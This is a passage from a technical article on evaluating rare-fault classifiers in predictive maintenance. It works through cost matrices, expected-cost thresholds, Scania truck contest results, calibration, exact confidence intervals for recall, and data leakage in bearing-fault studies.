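| Normal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Sensor drift | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Imbalance | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Bearing wear | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Shaft crack | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Multiplying each cell by the matching cell of the confusion matrix and adding the results gives 14,383 units. This is 18 more than before because the monitor labelled two normal samples as cracks, and each of these errors now adds 10 units instead of 1.

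### Choosing the label with the lowest expected cost

A total like this compares monitors after a test. If the model gives a probability for each class, as most do, the same matrix can also decide which label a sample should get. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the rule: work out the expected cost of every possible label and choose the lowest. With C(i, j) as the cost of predicting class j when the true class is i,

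expected cost of label j = P(class 1) × C(1, j) + … + P(class K) × C(K, j)

Suppose the gearbox model gives a sample a 90% chance of bearing wear, a 7% chance of being normal and a 3% chance of a shaft crack. The expected costs of the three plausible labels are:

- normal: 0.90 × 20 + 0.03 × 1,000 = 48.0
- bearing wear: 0.07 × 1 + 0.03 × 1,000 = 30.1
- shaft crack: 0.97 × 10 = 9.7

The cheapest label is "shaft crack", even though the model is 97% sure that the shaft is sound. Elkan compares this to a bank that refuses a large card payment although the payment is most likely legitimate. Choosing a label means acting as if it were true, and it can be worth acting on an unlikely possibility if ignoring it would be expensive enough. (Technicians may find such a label baffling, so it would be clearer to show them the recommended action and the probabilities separately.)

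### The threshold for a yes-or-no alarm

With only two labels, "normal" and "fault", the rule reduces to a single threshold. Let p be the probability of a fault. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × miss cost, and raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × false-alarm cost. If correct labels cost nothing, the alarm is cheaper when

p > false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

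If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. Elkan notes that standard learning methods use this threshold implicitly because they are designed to maximise accuracy. If a miss costs 9 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, and at 99 times it is 0.01. Only the ratio matters, so the operator doesn't need a price for either error, just the number of needless inspections they would accept to avoid one miss.

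Maximising F1 gives a different threshold. If a monitor labels n samples as faults, TP of them correctly, and there are P faults in all, then F1 = 2TP / (n + P). Labelling one more sample as a fault, when its chance of being one is p, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 if p is more than half of the current F1. F1 peaks when no such samples are left, so the best threshold is half of the highest achievable F1, a result that Lipton, Elkan and Narayanaswamy published in 2014. The result assumes a large sample and accurate probabilities.

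Setting this equal to the cost threshold shows how many false alarms F1 treats as equivalent to one miss. If the best achievable F1 is F, the number is (2 − F) / F:

| Best achievable F1 | Threshold | False alarms per miss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 9 |

The exchange rate depends on how well the model separates faults from normal samples, not on the machine. If better sensors raised the best F1 from 0.5 to 0.9, a team that tuned for F1 would go from accepting 3 false alarms to avoid one miss to accepting only 1.2, even though the fault would be just as dangerous.

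### A contest that F1 would have ranked in reverse

In 2016, the truck maker Scania supplied data for a contest to predict failures in the system that provides compressed air for braking and gear changes. Scania's *IDA2016Challenge* (2017), the description published with the data, gives the costs: 10 units for an unnecessary check by a mechanic and 500 for missing a faulty truck. The threshold is therefore 10 / 510, or about 0.02. The test set had 16,000 trucks, and these were the top three entries:

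| Place | False alarms | Misses | Cost | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 542 | 9 | 9,920 | 0.57 |
| Second | 490 | 12 | 10,900 | 0.59 |
| Third | 398 | 15 | 11,480 | 0.64 |

The three rank in the opposite order by F1. These F1 scores assume that 375 of the test trucks were faulty, a number that is usually quoted but not in Scania's description. The call for entries, Lindgren's *IDA 2016 Challenge* (2016), says the test set should have roughly the same mix of classes as the training set, which would mean about 267 faulty trucks and F1 scores of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.55. The order would be the same with any number of faulty trucks above 42.

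All three entries raised more false alarms than correct ones, which is reasonable when a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. A team that tuned for F1 and could reach about 0.64 would have set its threshold near 0.32, leaving a truck with a 30% chance of failure on the road. Spiegel, Mueller and colleagues (2018) likewise warn in *Cost-Sensitive Learning for Predictive Maintenance* that the model with the highest F1 can increase maintenance costs, and they propose choosing models by cost.

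### Five classes of urgency

The truck records that Kharazian and colleagues published, on an engine part known as Component X, also come from Scania. The table gives the exact range of each class, the number of test trucks in it and the full set of costs:

| True class | Time steps to failure | Test trucks | Predicted 0 | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 | Predicted 4 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
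| 0 | more than 48 | 4,903 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 24 to 48 | 26 | 200 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 to 24 | 15 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 to 12 | 41 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 to 6 | 60 | 500 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 0 |

Labelling every truck as class 4 is correct for only 1.2% of trucks, but it costs 49,671 units, which is less than the 56,100 units for labelling every truck as healthy.

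A trained model can beat both. Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X in Heavy-Duty Scania Trucks*, used only the latest reading from each truck, along with its specifications, to train several models based on decision trees. They chose an XGBoost model because it had the lowest cost on a separate validation set. Their published confusion matrix makes it possible to compare this model with the two fixed rules:

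| Classifier | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 | Recall for class 4 | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always class 0 | 97.2% | 0.958 | 0.197 | 0 | 56,100 |
| Always class 4 | 1.2% | 0.000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 49,671 |
| XGBoost | 35.8% | 0.512 | 0.114 | 0.85 | 37,733 |

Accuracy and both kinds of F1 are highest for the most expensive option, which never finds a failing part. The XGBoost model scores much lower because it flags 64% of the healthy trucks, and those false alarms make up 82% of its cost. However, it labels only 14 of the 142 trucks in classes 1 to 4 as healthy.

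The fixed rules are a useful check on published results. Dimidov and colleagues compare their model with three earlier ones. One of these, also an XGBoost model, has a listed cost of exactly 49,671, the same as the fixed rule that labels every truck class 4. Either the model gave every truck that label or the listed cost is the rule's rather than the model's.

The random forest in Yang and Iqbal's *Cost-Optimised Machine Learning Model Comparison for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) has the opposite problem. Its accuracy of 0.97 and macro F1 of 0.20 are almost the same as those of always predicting class 0, and Yang and Iqbal acknowledge that it correctly classified only two trucks from the failure classes. They combined it with two other models to reach a cost of 41,600, but this is not comparable with the figures above because they put the cost of always predicting class 0 at 8.62 units per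 truck, whereas it is 11.12 on the full test set.

The lowest cost published so far appears to be 36,314, from Kim and Kim (2026), in *Two-Stage LightGBM Framework for Cost-Sensitive Prediction of Impending Failures of Component X*. Their first stage separates healthy trucks from failing ones, with a threshold chosen to minimise cost, and their second stage picks one of the four failure classes. A CatBoost model by Dimidov and colleagues came within 410 units of this on the test trucks, which is less than the cost of labelling one class 4 truck healthy. (They had passed it over because it did slightly worse than XGBoost on the validation trucks.)

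However, Kim and Kim's model, which has the lowest total cost, catches fewer of the most urgent trucks (class 4) than the XGBoost model. It caught 46 of the 60, a recall of 0.77, while the XGBoost model caught 51. Kim and Kim write that earlier methods reduced cost at the expense of recall for class 4, but their own method does the same when compared with the XGBoost model. The gap is only five trucks, though it also appears in the validation set, where recall was 0.83 for Kim and Kim's model and 0.92 for the XGBoost model. Total cost is a sum over all the classes, so savings on the many healthy trucks can offset extra misses among the few urgent ones. A paper that reports cost should therefore also report the recall of each class.

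Kim and Kim describe their result as 3.8% cheaper than XGBoost, but that percentage does not apply to a repair bill. Scania's matrix has zeros on the diagonal because it counts only the extra cost of a wrong label, not the cost of repairing a worn part. Adding the cost of the right response to each row would raise every model's total by the same amount, so the models would keep their order but the percentage would shrink.

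### Why the middle classes disappear

Kim and Kim's model has almost no recall for classes 1 to 3, and the XGBoost model correctly labelled just one of the 82 trucks in those classes. Kim and Kim attribute this to the costs. Changing a truck's label from class 3 to class 4 raises the cost by 1 unit if the truck is really in class 0, 1 or 2 and by 7 units if it is in class 3, but lowers it by 200 if it is in class 4.

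If a truck has a 96% chance of being in class 3 and a 4% chance of being in class 4, the expected cost is 0.04 × 200 = 8.0 for the label "class 3" and 0.96 × 7 = 6.7 for "class 4", so the less likely label has the lower expected cost. A middle label has the lowest expected cost only if the model assigns some probability to a fault but almost none to the classes closer to failure. This seldom happens, because trucks a few time steps apart give similar readings.

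Elkan shows that the expected-cost rule never needs to choose a label if another label costs no more for every true class. Scania's middle labels come close to meeting this condition, though none quite does. *Cost-Sensitive Deep Learning for Scania Component X* therefore simplifies the task to predicting only whether a truck is healthy or at risk.

Near-zero recall for these classes is acceptable if the workshop would check every flagged truck straight away, regardless of class. A class 3 truck labelled class 4 then gets its check a little early. The low recall matters more if the fleet uses the classes to plan ahead, for example by ordering parts for class 2 trucks and calling in only class 4 trucks. Kim and Kim point out that classes 2 and 3 are useful for preventive maintenance and suggest changing the cost function or using separate thresholds for each class. If urgent visits disrupt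 deliveries much more than planned ones, the cost of an early alarm in the matrix should be higher than 7 or 8 units.

Adding up costs also assumes that the three-thousandth needless check costs no more than the first, which becomes less plausible as the number of false alarms grows. A workshop with room for 500 trucks would have to delay some checks, including some on trucks that were about to fail. Dimidov and colleagues acknowledge that so many false alarms turn prediction into something close to ordinary scheduled maintenance.

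### When the probabilities are wrong

The expected-cost rule depends on the model's probabilities, so they should be well calibrated. For example, about 1% of the samples given a 1% chance of a fault should have one. Calibration matters most when a miss has a very high cost, because the threshold is then a small probability, and an error of one percentage point can change many labels.

Chen and Zeng (2026), in *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning*, tested the rule on photographs of 4,452 sound welds and 100 defective ones. A missed defect costs 3,000 units and a false alarm costs 30, while correctly passing a sound weld costs 0.4 and catching a defect costs 26.4. Because correct labels also have costs, the threshold formula should use how much more each error costs than the correct label, which gives 29.6 / (29.6 + 2,973.6), or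 about 1%.

Their system can also answer "unsure" and send the weld to a person, which costs 20 units if the weld is sound and 41 if it is defective. The same rule handles this option, since an action doesn't need to correspond to a class. Asking a person has the lowest expected cost of the three actions when the probability of a defect is between 0.7% and 41%. When Chen and Zeng made human inspection ten times as expensive, "unsure" was never the cheapest answer, so the rule became to raise an alarm when that probability is above 1%.

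They applied this to one type of neural network trained in two ways, the second giving extra weight to the rare defects. The false-alarm rates in the table are not in the paper but follow from its costs and recalls:

| Training | Rule | Recall for defects | False-alarm rate | Cost per weld |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | More probable label | 50% | 0.2% | 33.9 |
| Plain | Lowest expected cost | 86% | 3% | 11.3 |
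| Extra weight on defects | More probable label | 91% | 2% | 7.5 |
| Extra weight on defects | Lowest expected cost | 97% | 26% | 10.5 |

The expected-cost rule cut the cost by two thirds for the network with plain training. It raised the cost by 40% for the network trained with extra weight on defects, because it flagged about a quarter of the sound welds. This second network was better at telling defects from sound welds but had worse calibration. The extra weight had probably inflated its defect probabilities, making a threshold of 1% far too low.

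Chen and Zeng found that a standard remedy, correcting all the probabilities with a single adjustment, raised the average cost by a statistically significant amount in all eight scenarios they tried. They suggest that the many sound welds dominate the fit of such an adjustment. Their own method uses the expected-cost rule only for welds that a first statistical check cannot settle. This reduced the costs to 9.6 with plain training and 6.5 with extra weight.

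A simpler remedy is to choose the threshold by trial. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes classifiers, whose probabilities are often too extreme but still rank samples in roughly the right order. Developers can calculate the total cost at every threshold on data the model did not train on, then choose the one with the lowest total. Kim and Kim did this for their first stage, using thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99.

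### The costs implied by other scores

Developers sometimes avoid cost matrices because the numbers seem arbitrary. Choosing a threshold by some other score doesn't avoid the problem, because each score also implies a cost for a miss. The simulation by Wade and colleagues, with 499 healthy cases for every faulty one, shows how much the implied costs can differ. The last column of the table adds these costs, which are not in their paper, to the large-sample results given earlier:

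| Score used to choose the threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | False alarms equivalent to one miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 0.17 | almost 0 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.42 | 0.001 | about 4 |
| Informedness | 0.96 | 0.06 | 499 |

Accuracy counts every error equally. The figure for F1 comes from the formula above, since the best achievable F1 in this simulation is about 0.40. For informedness, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate, one can write the expected cost per real fault as

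(1 − recall) × miss cost + 499 × false-alarm rate × false-alarm cost

If a miss costs 499 times as much as a false alarm, the expected cost per fault equals the miss cost multiplied by (1 − informedness), so maximising informedness minimises cost. At any other ratio, a different threshold would usually have a lower cost.

Informedness therefore weights a miss according to how rare the fault is. If a fault becomes ten times rarer, the threshold that maximizes informedness does not change, so the operator gets about ten times as many false alarms for each fault caught.

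Wade and colleagues describe how the US Army team trained tens of thousands of models on rotorcraft gearbox data, with 35 healthy samples for every faulty one. The team judged the models primarily by informedness, but to choose among the last 15 candidates it set separate requirements for recall and the false-alarm rate, which makes the trade-off between them visible.

The simulation also shows that setting a threshold from very few faults is risky. In samples of 1,000 cases with only two faults, recall averaged 1.0 for the informedness threshold, 0.59 for the F1 threshold and 0.32 for the accuracy threshold. All three fell as the samples grew. Wade and colleagues measured recall on the same cases they had used to choose the threshold, so the threshold could fit the two faults almost perfectly. Developers should choose the threshold on one set of data and measure recall on another.

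### Weighting an average by importance

Another option is to keep a single average but weight each class by its importance. Gupta, Tatbul and colleagues (2020), in *Class-Weighted Evaluation Metrics for Imbalanced Data Classification*, call this weighted balanced accuracy:

weighted balanced accuracy = w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ

Here Rᵢ is the recall of class i, and the weights add up to 1. Macro recall is the special case where all the weights are equal.

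If each class's weight is proportional to its frequency multiplied by its severity, the score is the risk formula rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. For the gearbox monitor, using the single severities from the previous section and a cost of 1 for any false alarm, shaft crack gets 58% of the weight and normal gets 26%. The score is 0.585, compared with 0.829 for macro recall. It falls short of 1 by 0.415, which is the monitor's harm, 14,365 units, divided by the 34,600 units it would cause if it got every sample wrong.

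Gupta and colleagues also propose weighting each class by its rarity, for cases where rare classes matter most. They tested this on three programs that sort the messages in computer logs into types. On macOS logs, Spell ranked first by macro recall, but Drain ranked first by the rarity-weighted score. They explain that the two programs differ in how well they classify infrequent messages, which include the failures that need an immediate response.

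Weighting classes by rarity instead of severity is risky in a fault monitor. In the gearbox test set, it would give shaft crack 82% of the weight and normal only 0.2%, so false alarms would barely count. The original monitor would score 0.42, while one that labelled every sample a crack would score 0.82. With frequency and severity as weights, the always-crack monitor would still score 0.578, almost as high as the original under the same weights, because weights on recall treat a needless shutdown the same as a needless inspection. The full cost matrix assigns these errors different costs. Under it, always predicting a crack costs 99,800 units, about seven times as much as the original monitor.

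### How wrong the costs can be

An operator who doubts the costs can work out the range of costs over which the decision stays the same. In the air-pressure contest, the winner had 144 more false alarms than the third-placed entry and 6 fewer misses, so it is cheaper whenever a miss costs more than 144 / 6 = 24 times as much as a false alarm. Scania's ratio was 50, so its experts could have overestimated the cost of a miss by a factor of two without changing the winner. The second-placed entry is not the cheapest of the three at any ratio.

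The same calculation can compare the three thresholds in the simulation. The accuracy threshold has the lowest total cost when a miss costs less than about 2 false alarms, the F1 threshold when a miss costs between about 2 and 54, and the informedness threshold when it costs more than that. An operator who is sure that a miss costs at least as much as 100 false alarms can rule out the first two without settling on an exact figure.

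For Component X, Dimidov and colleagues point out that the contest did not specify at what cost a fleet manager would prefer prediction to scheduled maintenance. Their confusion matrix can be used to estimate this roughly. If all the costs for healthy trucks change by the same factor and the other costs stay fixed, the XGBoost model is cheaper than checking every truck or checking none as long as the factor is between about 0.34 and 1.6. The highest cost of a needless check, which Scania put at 10 units, could therefore be anywhere from 3.4 to 16. Below that range, checking every truck would be cheaper, and above it, checking none would be. Adjusting the threshold as the costs change could widen the range, because the model could flag fewer trucks as checks became more expensive.

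## How much a few test examples can show

Recall can be as uncertain as the costs. The gearbox monitor caught 6 of 20 cracked-shaft samples, a recall of 0.30, but on another 20 it might have caught 4 or 9. The operator wants to know the true recall, which is the share the monitor would catch if it were tested on every crack of the same kind. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true recall.

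### The exact interval

If the true recall is R and the test cases are independent, the chance of catching exactly k of n cracks is

P(k) = C(n, k) × R^k × (1 − R)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. The Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, keeps every value of R that would not make the observed result too surprising. For a 95% interval, "too surprising" means a chance below 2.5% in either direction:

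- The lower limit is the R at which the monitor would catch 6 or more of 20 cracks only 2.5% of the time. This is 0.12.
- The upper limit is the R at which it would catch 6 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. This is 0.54.

*Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide to testing detectors, shows that both limits are quantiles of the beta distribution. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 6, 15) gives the lower limit and BETA.INV(0.975, 7, 14) gives the upper limit.

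The 95% describes the method, in that at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall if the developers repeated the test many times with new cracks. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, examines how much wider the intervals must be to guarantee this. Approximate intervals are shorter, but they reach 95% only on average and can fall below it for some values of the true recall.

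The usual textbook approximation, recall plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.10 to 0.50 here, which is not far off. But if a monitor catches 20 of 20 cracks, the standard error is zero, so the formula gives a range from 1.00 to 1.00 and wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Lu recommends exact or Bayesian methods for samples smaller than about 20 to 40.

A wide interval doesn't always change the decision. With a severity of 1,000 and a recall between 0.12 and 0.54, the monitor's errors on 20 cracks would cause about 9,100 to 17,600 units of harm. All its other errors cause 365, so cracks are the main problem at either end of the interval.

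### Tests with no misses

A monitor with a true recall of R catches all n cracks in a test with probability R^n. To find the lowest recall that a perfect result leaves plausible, one sets this probability to 5%:

R^n = 0.05, so R = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 of 20 cracks, this gives 0.86. (The whole 5% goes on one side because recall cannot exceed 1. The limits below for results of all or none are one-sided in the same way.) Solving for n instead gives the number of cases needed to show a given recall:

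n = ln 0.05 / ln R

After a test with no misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln R is close to −(1 − R) when R is near 1. This approximation is called the rule of three. Drug-safety staff use it for side effects that nobody had in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups by age or sex, where n is the size of the subgroup. For a fault class, n is likewise the number of test examples in that class, not the size of the whole test set.

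The table shows how many independent cracks a test needs at 95% confidence. The last column assumes that 0.2% of samples are cracks, as in the gearbox test set.

| Recall to show | Cracks needed with no misses | Cracks needed with one miss | Total samples with no misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 | 14,500 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 149,500 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 1,497,500 |

*Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a US Army report on reliability testing, also gives the figures of 29 cases with no failure and 46 with one. These show 90% reliability with 95% confidence, but the report's summary reverses the two percentages. Showing 95% reliability with 90% confidence would take 45 cases with no failure or 77 with one.

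Developers have to choose the number of cases before the test. Suppose they plan to test 29 cracks, the monitor misses one, and they extend the test to 46 in the hope of no more misses. A monitor with a true recall of exactly 0.90 then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from just under 5% to about 7%.

A strict test also fails many good monitors. One with a true recall of 0.95 would catch all 29 cracks only 23% of the time. Testers can avoid this by failing a monitor only when the evidence shows that it falls short, but then they accept many bad ones. Lu gives an example with a required detection rate of 0.95 and 20 trials, in which an instrument fails only if it detects 16 or fewer. An instrument with a true rate of 0.80 would pass 41% of the time, and one with 0.70 would pass 11%. Finding no evidence that recall is below 0.95 is therefore much weaker than showing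 that it is at least 0.95. Developers should have to show that it is at least 0.95 when the fault can destroy the machine.

### What published counts support

When a class has few test examples, its true recall can be much higher or lower than the measured recall. In the milling-machine study, each run had only three test cases of random failure and eight of tool wear, so a model that found none of them could have a true recall of up to 0.63 for random failure and 0.31 for tool wear. Using all the data would have limited benefit, because the dataset contains just 46 tool-wear failures and 19 random ones, according to *AI-Driven Predictive Maintenance with Environmental Context Integration for Connected Vehicles* (2026). Even if a model caught all 46 tool-wear failures, we could conclude only that its recall for that fault is at least 0.94.

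Kim and Kim's model caught 46 of the 60 Scania trucks closest to failure, which gives an interval for its recall of about 0.64 to 0.87. The XGBoost model's recall of 0.85 falls within that interval. Both models were tested on the same 60 trucks, so comparing them truck by truck would be a more sensitive test. But XGBoost caught only five more trucks, so the p-value would be at least 0.06 even if XGBoost were right every time the two models disagreed.

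Xiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *G-SHARE*, had far fewer cases. Their system uses a language model to work through a nine-step guideline and sort reports of human error at Chinese nuclear power plants into seven causes. They collected 266 reports, and an expert labelled 30 of them for the test. Of these, 23 belong to one class, "violation", and three of the seven classes have no cases at all. The best version of the system had an accuracy of 83.3% and a macro F1 of 0.605. The ranges in this table are not in the paper but follow from its counts:

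| Class | Correct | Plausible true recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violation | 23 of 23 | at least 0.88 |
| Management deficiency | 0 of 3 | at most 0.63 |
| Deliberate sabotage | 1 of 3 | 0.01 to 0.91 |
| Negligence | 1 of 1 | at least 0.05 |

The test therefore provides useful evidence about violations but very little about anything else. Xiao and colleagues themselves warn that a single error can greatly change recall for the small classes.

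The macro F1 is just as fragile. It averages the scores for four classes, which are 0.92, 0, 0.50 and 1 according to the published errors. The score of 1 comes from the only negligence case. If the system had labelled that case a violation, macro F1 would have fallen from 0.605 to 0.350 and accuracy from 83.3% to 80.0%. Xiao and colleagues report these same lower figures for another run with all the components of the improved prompt, so this one case may well explain the whole difference between the runs.

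The reported interval for macro F1, from 0.295 to 0.750, comes from bootstrapping. This means drawing 30 cases at random from the 30 test cases, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score, here 10,000 times. A given case is absent from about 36% of such draws, so more than a third of them had no negligence case to score.

### A narrow interval on an average

Macro F1 can have a very narrow interval even when each class has few cases. *GPUAlert* (Agarwal and Ekbal, 2026) reads the logs of failed jobs on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, and names the cause of the failure. It made one error in a test on 474 logs in 15 classes. Its reported macro F1 was 0.998, with a bootstrap interval from 0.993 to 1.000.

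Injecting 12 kinds of fault into training jobs on one machine produced 360 of these logs, an average of 30 per class. If the tool labels all 30 logs in a class correctly, its true recall for that class could still be as low as 0.905 at 95% confidence, so it could miss nearly one in ten failures of that kind. For 95% confidence in all 12 classes at once, one has to allow for a recall as low as 0.83 in each.

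The reported interval is so narrow because a bootstrap only reuses logs already in the test set. Thirteen of the 15 classes had no errors, so they have a perfect score in every draw, and all the variation comes from how often a draw includes the one mislabelled log. The bootstrap can't account for kinds of log that the tool would get wrong but that nobody collected. The exact method partly can, because it is based on how often a weaker tool would get the same perfect result by luck.

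Even at face value, the interval allows one class to have an F1 as low as 0.895. This is the bound given earlier for the worst class, applied to a macro F1 of 0.993 over 15 classes.

Agarwal and Ekbal acknowledge some of these limits. They could not reproduce three of the failures on their machine, so they used made-up logs, and they state that the results for these classes are not evidence of real-world detection. They also tested the tool on 24 logs from public issue trackers that were not used during development. It got 23 right, which gives an interval of 0.79 to 1.00 for its accuracy. This test is probably the better guide to how the tool would do elsewhere, but 24 logs are far too few to assess 15 classes separately.

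### Many samples from one cracked shaft

All these calculations assume independent cases, but samples from the same shaft tend to get the same label. Suppose the 20 cracked-shaft samples are short windows of vibration from only four shafts, with five windows each. A common approximation for the number of independent cases that such data are worth is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of windows per shaft and ρ is the correlation between the results for two windows from the same shaft. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.8, the 20 windows are worth about 4.8 independent cases. With perfect correlation they are worth four, and a monitor that labelled all 20 correctly would have shown a recall of at least 0.47, not 0.86. In the extreme case, 2,995 windows from one shaft are a single event and show almost nothing about other shafts.

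One test set in the bearing study by Vieira and colleagues, from the University of Ottawa, has up to 240 one-second segments, but these come from only 24 recordings and include just two damaged bearings for each of the four fault types. Vieira and colleagues repeated the test with 100 different choices of bearings. They measured AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random sample with the fault a higher score than a random sample without it, so guessing gives 50%. For damage to the cage that holds the balls in place, the average was 80.8%, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points between splits, so the result depended heavily on which bearings were in the test set. The other three fault types averaged above 96.7%. Repeating the split gives a steadier average, but all 100 tests drew on the same 20 bearings.

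### When training and test share a bearing

Dependence is a bigger problem if windows from one machine are in both the training and test data. Each bearing has its own vibration signature, so a model can learn to recognise the bearing and give it the label it had in training. This is a form of data leakage, because the model can use information in the test that it would not have in service.

Vieira and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulation of 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Three features carried some information about the fault, and each bearing also had one feature that served only to identify it. The best possible accuracy from the fault features was 90.3%. Both models they tried exceeded this limit when the test samples came from bearings also in the training data. They could do so only by recognising individual bearings.

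They then measured leakage in three real datasets. Earlier comparisons had changed the training data along with the test data, so a lower score might have come from training on fewer bearings. Vieira and colleagues kept each trained model fixed and changed only what they tested it on. These are the average AUROC scores for a neural network that takes the raw vibration signal:

| Dataset | New bearings | Bearings also used in training | Unused parts of the training recordings |
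|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Paderborn | 53.2% | 85.9% | 98.2% |
| Case Western Reserve | 66.4% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Ottawa | 91.8% | 94.2% | 99.2% |

The test recordings in the middle column differ from the training data in load, speed or damage severity, which many researchers would consider a fair test. On the Paderborn data, the same model is barely better than guessing on new bearings but looks nearly perfect on unused parts of recordings it was trained on. The gap is smaller on the Ottawa data, probably partly because they include more bearings in more states of health and because only some of the test recordings in the middle column came from bearings in the training data.

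Such splits are common. Vieira and colleagues looked at 18 papers from 2025 on bearing faults, most of which reported scores above 98%. Eight used random splits, nine split their data by operating condition, and one did not specify its method. None described a split by bearing. A few earlier studies report strong results with what appears to be a proper split, including 98.3% accuracy in the original Paderborn paper, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce those results.

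A confidence interval does not correct for leakage. More windows from the same bearings would narrow the interval around the wrong value. The gearbox monitor's developers should therefore keep all data from one shaft on the same side of the train-test split, and report the number of cracked shafts alongside the number of samples.

### The worst of ten classes

The lowest recall in a table is partly a matter of luck. Imagine a monitor with ten fault classes, each with a true recall of 0.90 and 20 independent test cases. For any one class, the chance of catching 16 or fewer is 13%. The chance that this happens to at least one of the ten is

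1 − (1 − 0.133)^10 = 0.76

So even when the classifier is equally good on all ten classes, the table will show at least one class with a recall of 0.80 or less about three times in four. The chance that at least one has a recall of 0.85 or less is 98%.

This can mislead developers who try to fix the worst class. They might collect more data for it, retrain the model and find that recall on 20 fresh cases has risen from 0.80 to 0.90. That rise would be expected even if the retraining did nothing, because the first score was low by chance. To check whether the retraining helped, they can run the old model on the fresh cases too.

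Classes with few test cases are especially likely to rank last in measured recall. A class with a true recall of 0.90 and three test cases will have a measured recall of 0.67 or less 27% of the time. With 500 cases, a result that low would practically never happen. Some of a classifier's apparent weakness on rare faults may therefore be noise.

In the example with ten classes, however, the chance that at least one class scores 13 of 20 or below is only about 2%, so a recall of 0.65 would be good evidence of a real weakness. The gearbox monitor's 6 of 20 is far below what chance could explain if the true recall were 0.90 and the samples were independent.

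Chance can also make a class's measured recall too high. A class with 18 of 20 correct has a measured recall of 0.90, but the test shows only that the true value is at least 0.72. For a dangerous fault, the lower limit is the safer figure to use, whether or not the class has the lowest measured recall.

### Combining campaigns, seeded faults and simulation

If one test campaign has too few cracks, the developers can combine the results of several. Three campaigns that each catch 19 of 20 cracks show a recall of at least 0.78 separately and at least 0.88 together. Combining them makes sense only if the monitor and its alarm threshold stayed the same, the campaigns used different shafts, and the cracks were of similar kinds. If one campaign catches 29 of 30 large cracks and another catches 1 of 10 small ones, the combined recall of 0.75 matches the recall for neither size and would change with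 the mix of sizes.

Engineers can get many more cases from seeded faults, at sizes and speeds they choose. If the monitor misses a large saw cut in a shaft, that is strong evidence of a problem, but catching the cut is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a crack that grew in service, which may produce different sensor readings. According to Vieira and colleagues, the makers of the Paderborn dataset found that models trained on artificially damaged bearings did poorly on naturally worn ones, so they left the artificial damage out of their own tests.

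Simulation can easily produce 2,995 cracks. If the monitor detects all of them, its recall on the simulator's cracks is at least 0.999, provided that the cases are independent and not small variations on a few. The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error within the simulation, not the possibility that the simulated vibration is wrong. Simulation is most useful for finding conditions in which the monitor fails, which engineers can then try to reproduce on a real machine.

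Bayesian methods can combine real and simulated test results in one estimate. Lu describes how to start with a prior distribution, which expresses beliefs about recall before the test, and update it with the results. Suppose the developers start by treating every recall value as equally likely, then add the results for 20 real cracks, of which the classifier caught 6. The average estimate is 0.32. If they also add 100 simulated cracks, of which it caught 90, and count each as a real one, the estimate rises to 0.80. If they count each as a tenth of a real crack, it is 0.50. The estimate depends mostly on how far they trust the simulation, so a report should give the result for real cracks separately.

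### Wrong labels in a rare class

An interval also doesn't account for errors in the test labels. A few wrong labels hardly affect the results for a class of 9,000, but they can badly distort the results for a class of 20. If technicians recorded 0.1% of the 9,000 normal gearbox samples as cracks, 9 of the 29 samples labelled as cracks would actually be normal. A perfect monitor would classify those 9 as normal, so its measured recall on cracks would be 20/29, or 0.69.

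Errors in the other direction make a monitor look better than it is. If 10 more shafts had cracks that neither the technicians nor the monitor noticed, the test set would list them as normal. The monitor's true recall would be 6/30, or 0.20, but the developers would still report 0.30. This is especially likely when technicians open a machine only after the monitor raises an alarm.

Experts make mistakes too. Xiao and colleagues relied on one expert with more than 15 years of experience. In four of the 30 cases, they found that the expert's answers to the guideline's questions were inconsistent with the final label, and they revised the answers. In a class with three cases, changing one label could move recall by a third or more.

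With only 20 recorded cracks, a second expert can check them all. The expert should do this without seeing the monitor's answers, and should also check a sample of the cases recorded as normal. If the expert rechecked only the 14 cracks that the monitor got wrong, every correction would count in the monitor's favour, while any wrong labels among the 6 it got right would remain.

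## What changes between the test set and service

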